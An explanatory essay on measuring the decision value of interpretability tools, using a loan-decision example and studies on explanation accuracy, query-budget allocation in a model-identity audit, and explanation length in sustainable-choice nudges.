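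In the loan example, an ideal decision-maker gets every answer right from the application form, while base rates alone give 50 per cent, so the theoretic value is 50 points. Unaided readers get 60 per cent, so the human-complementary value is 40 points. Both values are the same for all three tools. The behavioural values are the original gains of 4, 15 and 22 points. The verbaliser's 22 points are 55 per cent of the possible 40-point improvement.

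Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that this is an advantage. The ceiling is a property of the task, so a researcher can check whether the task leaves room for a tool to help before testing any. Guo and colleagues found tasks that left little room. In a study where people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements had missed, so similar scores are weak evidence that the explanation methods are equally good.

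Hullman recommends specifying what is uncertain, which actions are available, what the decision-maker sees and how each outcome is scored. Researchers often get the scoring wrong in user studies by telling participants one rule, or none, and then evaluating them by another. A loan officer who believes wrongful refusals matter most will make different errors from one who tries to be right as often as possible.

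The framework can also distinguish between adding information and making existing information easier to use. Guo and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen3-14B, to judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments, and showed it between one and five SAE features. For an ideal reader, the value of the features stopped rising at three, but Qwen's accuracy gain kept rising, from 2 points with three features to 3 with four and 4 with five. The last two features apparently added no information for an ideal reader but helped Qwen, a limited reader, use the information it already had.

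Decision value can include the cost of reading, so it needs no exchange rate between tokens and bits. Suppose the loan reader's time costs €36 an hour, or one cent a second. If each right answer is worth €5, then after subtracting the cost of reading time, the attribution list is worth €0.75 − €0.10 = €0.65 per question and the verbaliser €1.10 − €0.90 = €0.20. At €20 per right answer, the list is worth €2.90 and the verbaliser €3.50. The verbaliser is the better choice when a right answer is worth more than about €11.40.

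The ranking is precise, but it applies only to the decision the researcher chose. If the bank instead wanted to find the applicants for whom the model's output is least certain, the probe's score might be all it needed. A researcher who wants a tool to look good could search for a decision that favors it, so it is best to fix the task and the scoring before seeing any results.

### How much of a lead comes from the budget

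When the winning tool also had the larger budget, an experimenter can measure how much of its lead came from the budget by giving the losing tool the same budget. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) did this for IRIS, a method of checking whether an online service runs the AI model it advertises. IRIS prompts the service for random digits or strings, because models differ in how they are biased when producing them. Some pairs of models are harder to tell apart, so IRIS uses a small pilot on known models to set the number of queries for each pair.

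The comparison keeps the prompt and classifier fixed and varies only the number of queries and their allocation. The target is an AUROC of 0.99 in distinguishing the advertised model from a substitute.

| How the audit allocates queries | Average queries per pair | Share of 30 model pairs that reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Three for every pair | 3 | 60% |
| The same larger number for every pair | about 9 | 73% |
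| More for pairs that look hard in the pilot | about 9 | 87% |
| The best allocation in hindsight | about 9 | 90% |

The larger budget accounted for 13 points of the 27-point lead over the three-query rule, and better allocation accounted for the other 14. Each share amounts to four pairs out of 30, so the split is less precise than it looks. With a different prompt, adaptive allocation reached the target on 80 per cent of pairs and the fixed rule on 77 per cent, a difference of one pair. With easy prompts, the two methods did not differ. The budget counts only queries to the service under audit, so it leaves out the pilot.

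The general formula, with S for the score, is:

S(new, large) − S(old, small) = [S(old, large) − S(old, small)] + [S(new, large) − S(old, large)]

The first bracket is the effect of the budget and the second is the effect of the method. Changing the method first and then enlarging the budget is equally valid, but can give different results. In the loan example, the verbaliser with 500 tokens leads the attribution list with 50 by 7 points. Giving the list 500 tokens adds nothing, so all 7 points count as the effect of the method. But replacing the list with the verbaliser at 50 tokens lowers the gain by 12 points, and enlarging the budget then raises it by 19. An experimenter can show that the verbaliser's lead depends on the larger budget only by reporting all four combinations. Zhang and colleagues do not report the fourth combination, adaptive allocation with an average of three queries.

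The losing tool should also be tested with output that makes good use of the larger budget. An attribution list for one application cannot fill 500 tokens, but lists for ten applications could. If using ten lists raised the attribution tool's gain from 15 to 20 points, the budget would account for 5 points of the verbaliser's 7-point lead and the method for the other 2.

### When length is part of the method

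Any correction for length faces the objection that length may be part of how a tool works. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* supports this objection with data from 529 people who chose between coffees or hotels. Explanations that plainly disclosed a product's environmental credentials averaged 29 words and left choices essentially unchanged. Those that described the benefit averaged 37.2 words and led people to choose the sustainable option 69 per cent of the time. Those that mentioned what other customers chose averaged 36.7 words and led people to choose it 67 per cent of the time.

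The researchers chose not to adjust their main results for word count. An explanation's style determines its length, so length is a post-treatment variable, and adjusting for it would remove part of the style's effect. In a separate check, they found that length did not predict choice. The study's baseline explanations, which had no environmental content, support this finding. They averaged 34.1 words, five more than plain disclosure, but choices were about the same.

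Adjusting for length can also create a spurious effect. Suppose the verbaliser writes more about complicated applications, which are also harder to judge. Accuracy will then be lowest where its descriptions are longest. A statistical model that includes length could attribute the low accuracy to length, and so overestimate how well the verbaliser would do if it wrote less.

The answer to the objection depends on whether someone wants to know which tool to use or why a tool works. A bank choosing a tool, like a company auditing a model before release, should test each one at the length where it works best and count the reading time and computing it needs against it. The test should include a token cap only if the bank's staff will work under one.

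A researcher who claims that a verbaliser reads a model's activations better than an attribution method does is making a causal claim. Testing it requires an experiment that randomly assigns short and long versions of each tool's output, includes controls of equal length, and gives the weaker tool the larger budget. The objection to statistical adjustment does not apply to such an experiment, because length is itself a treatment. However, an experimenter can shorten a message only so far. Telling shoppers what other customers chose, for example, takes some minimum number of words, and cutting below that number removes what is being tested.
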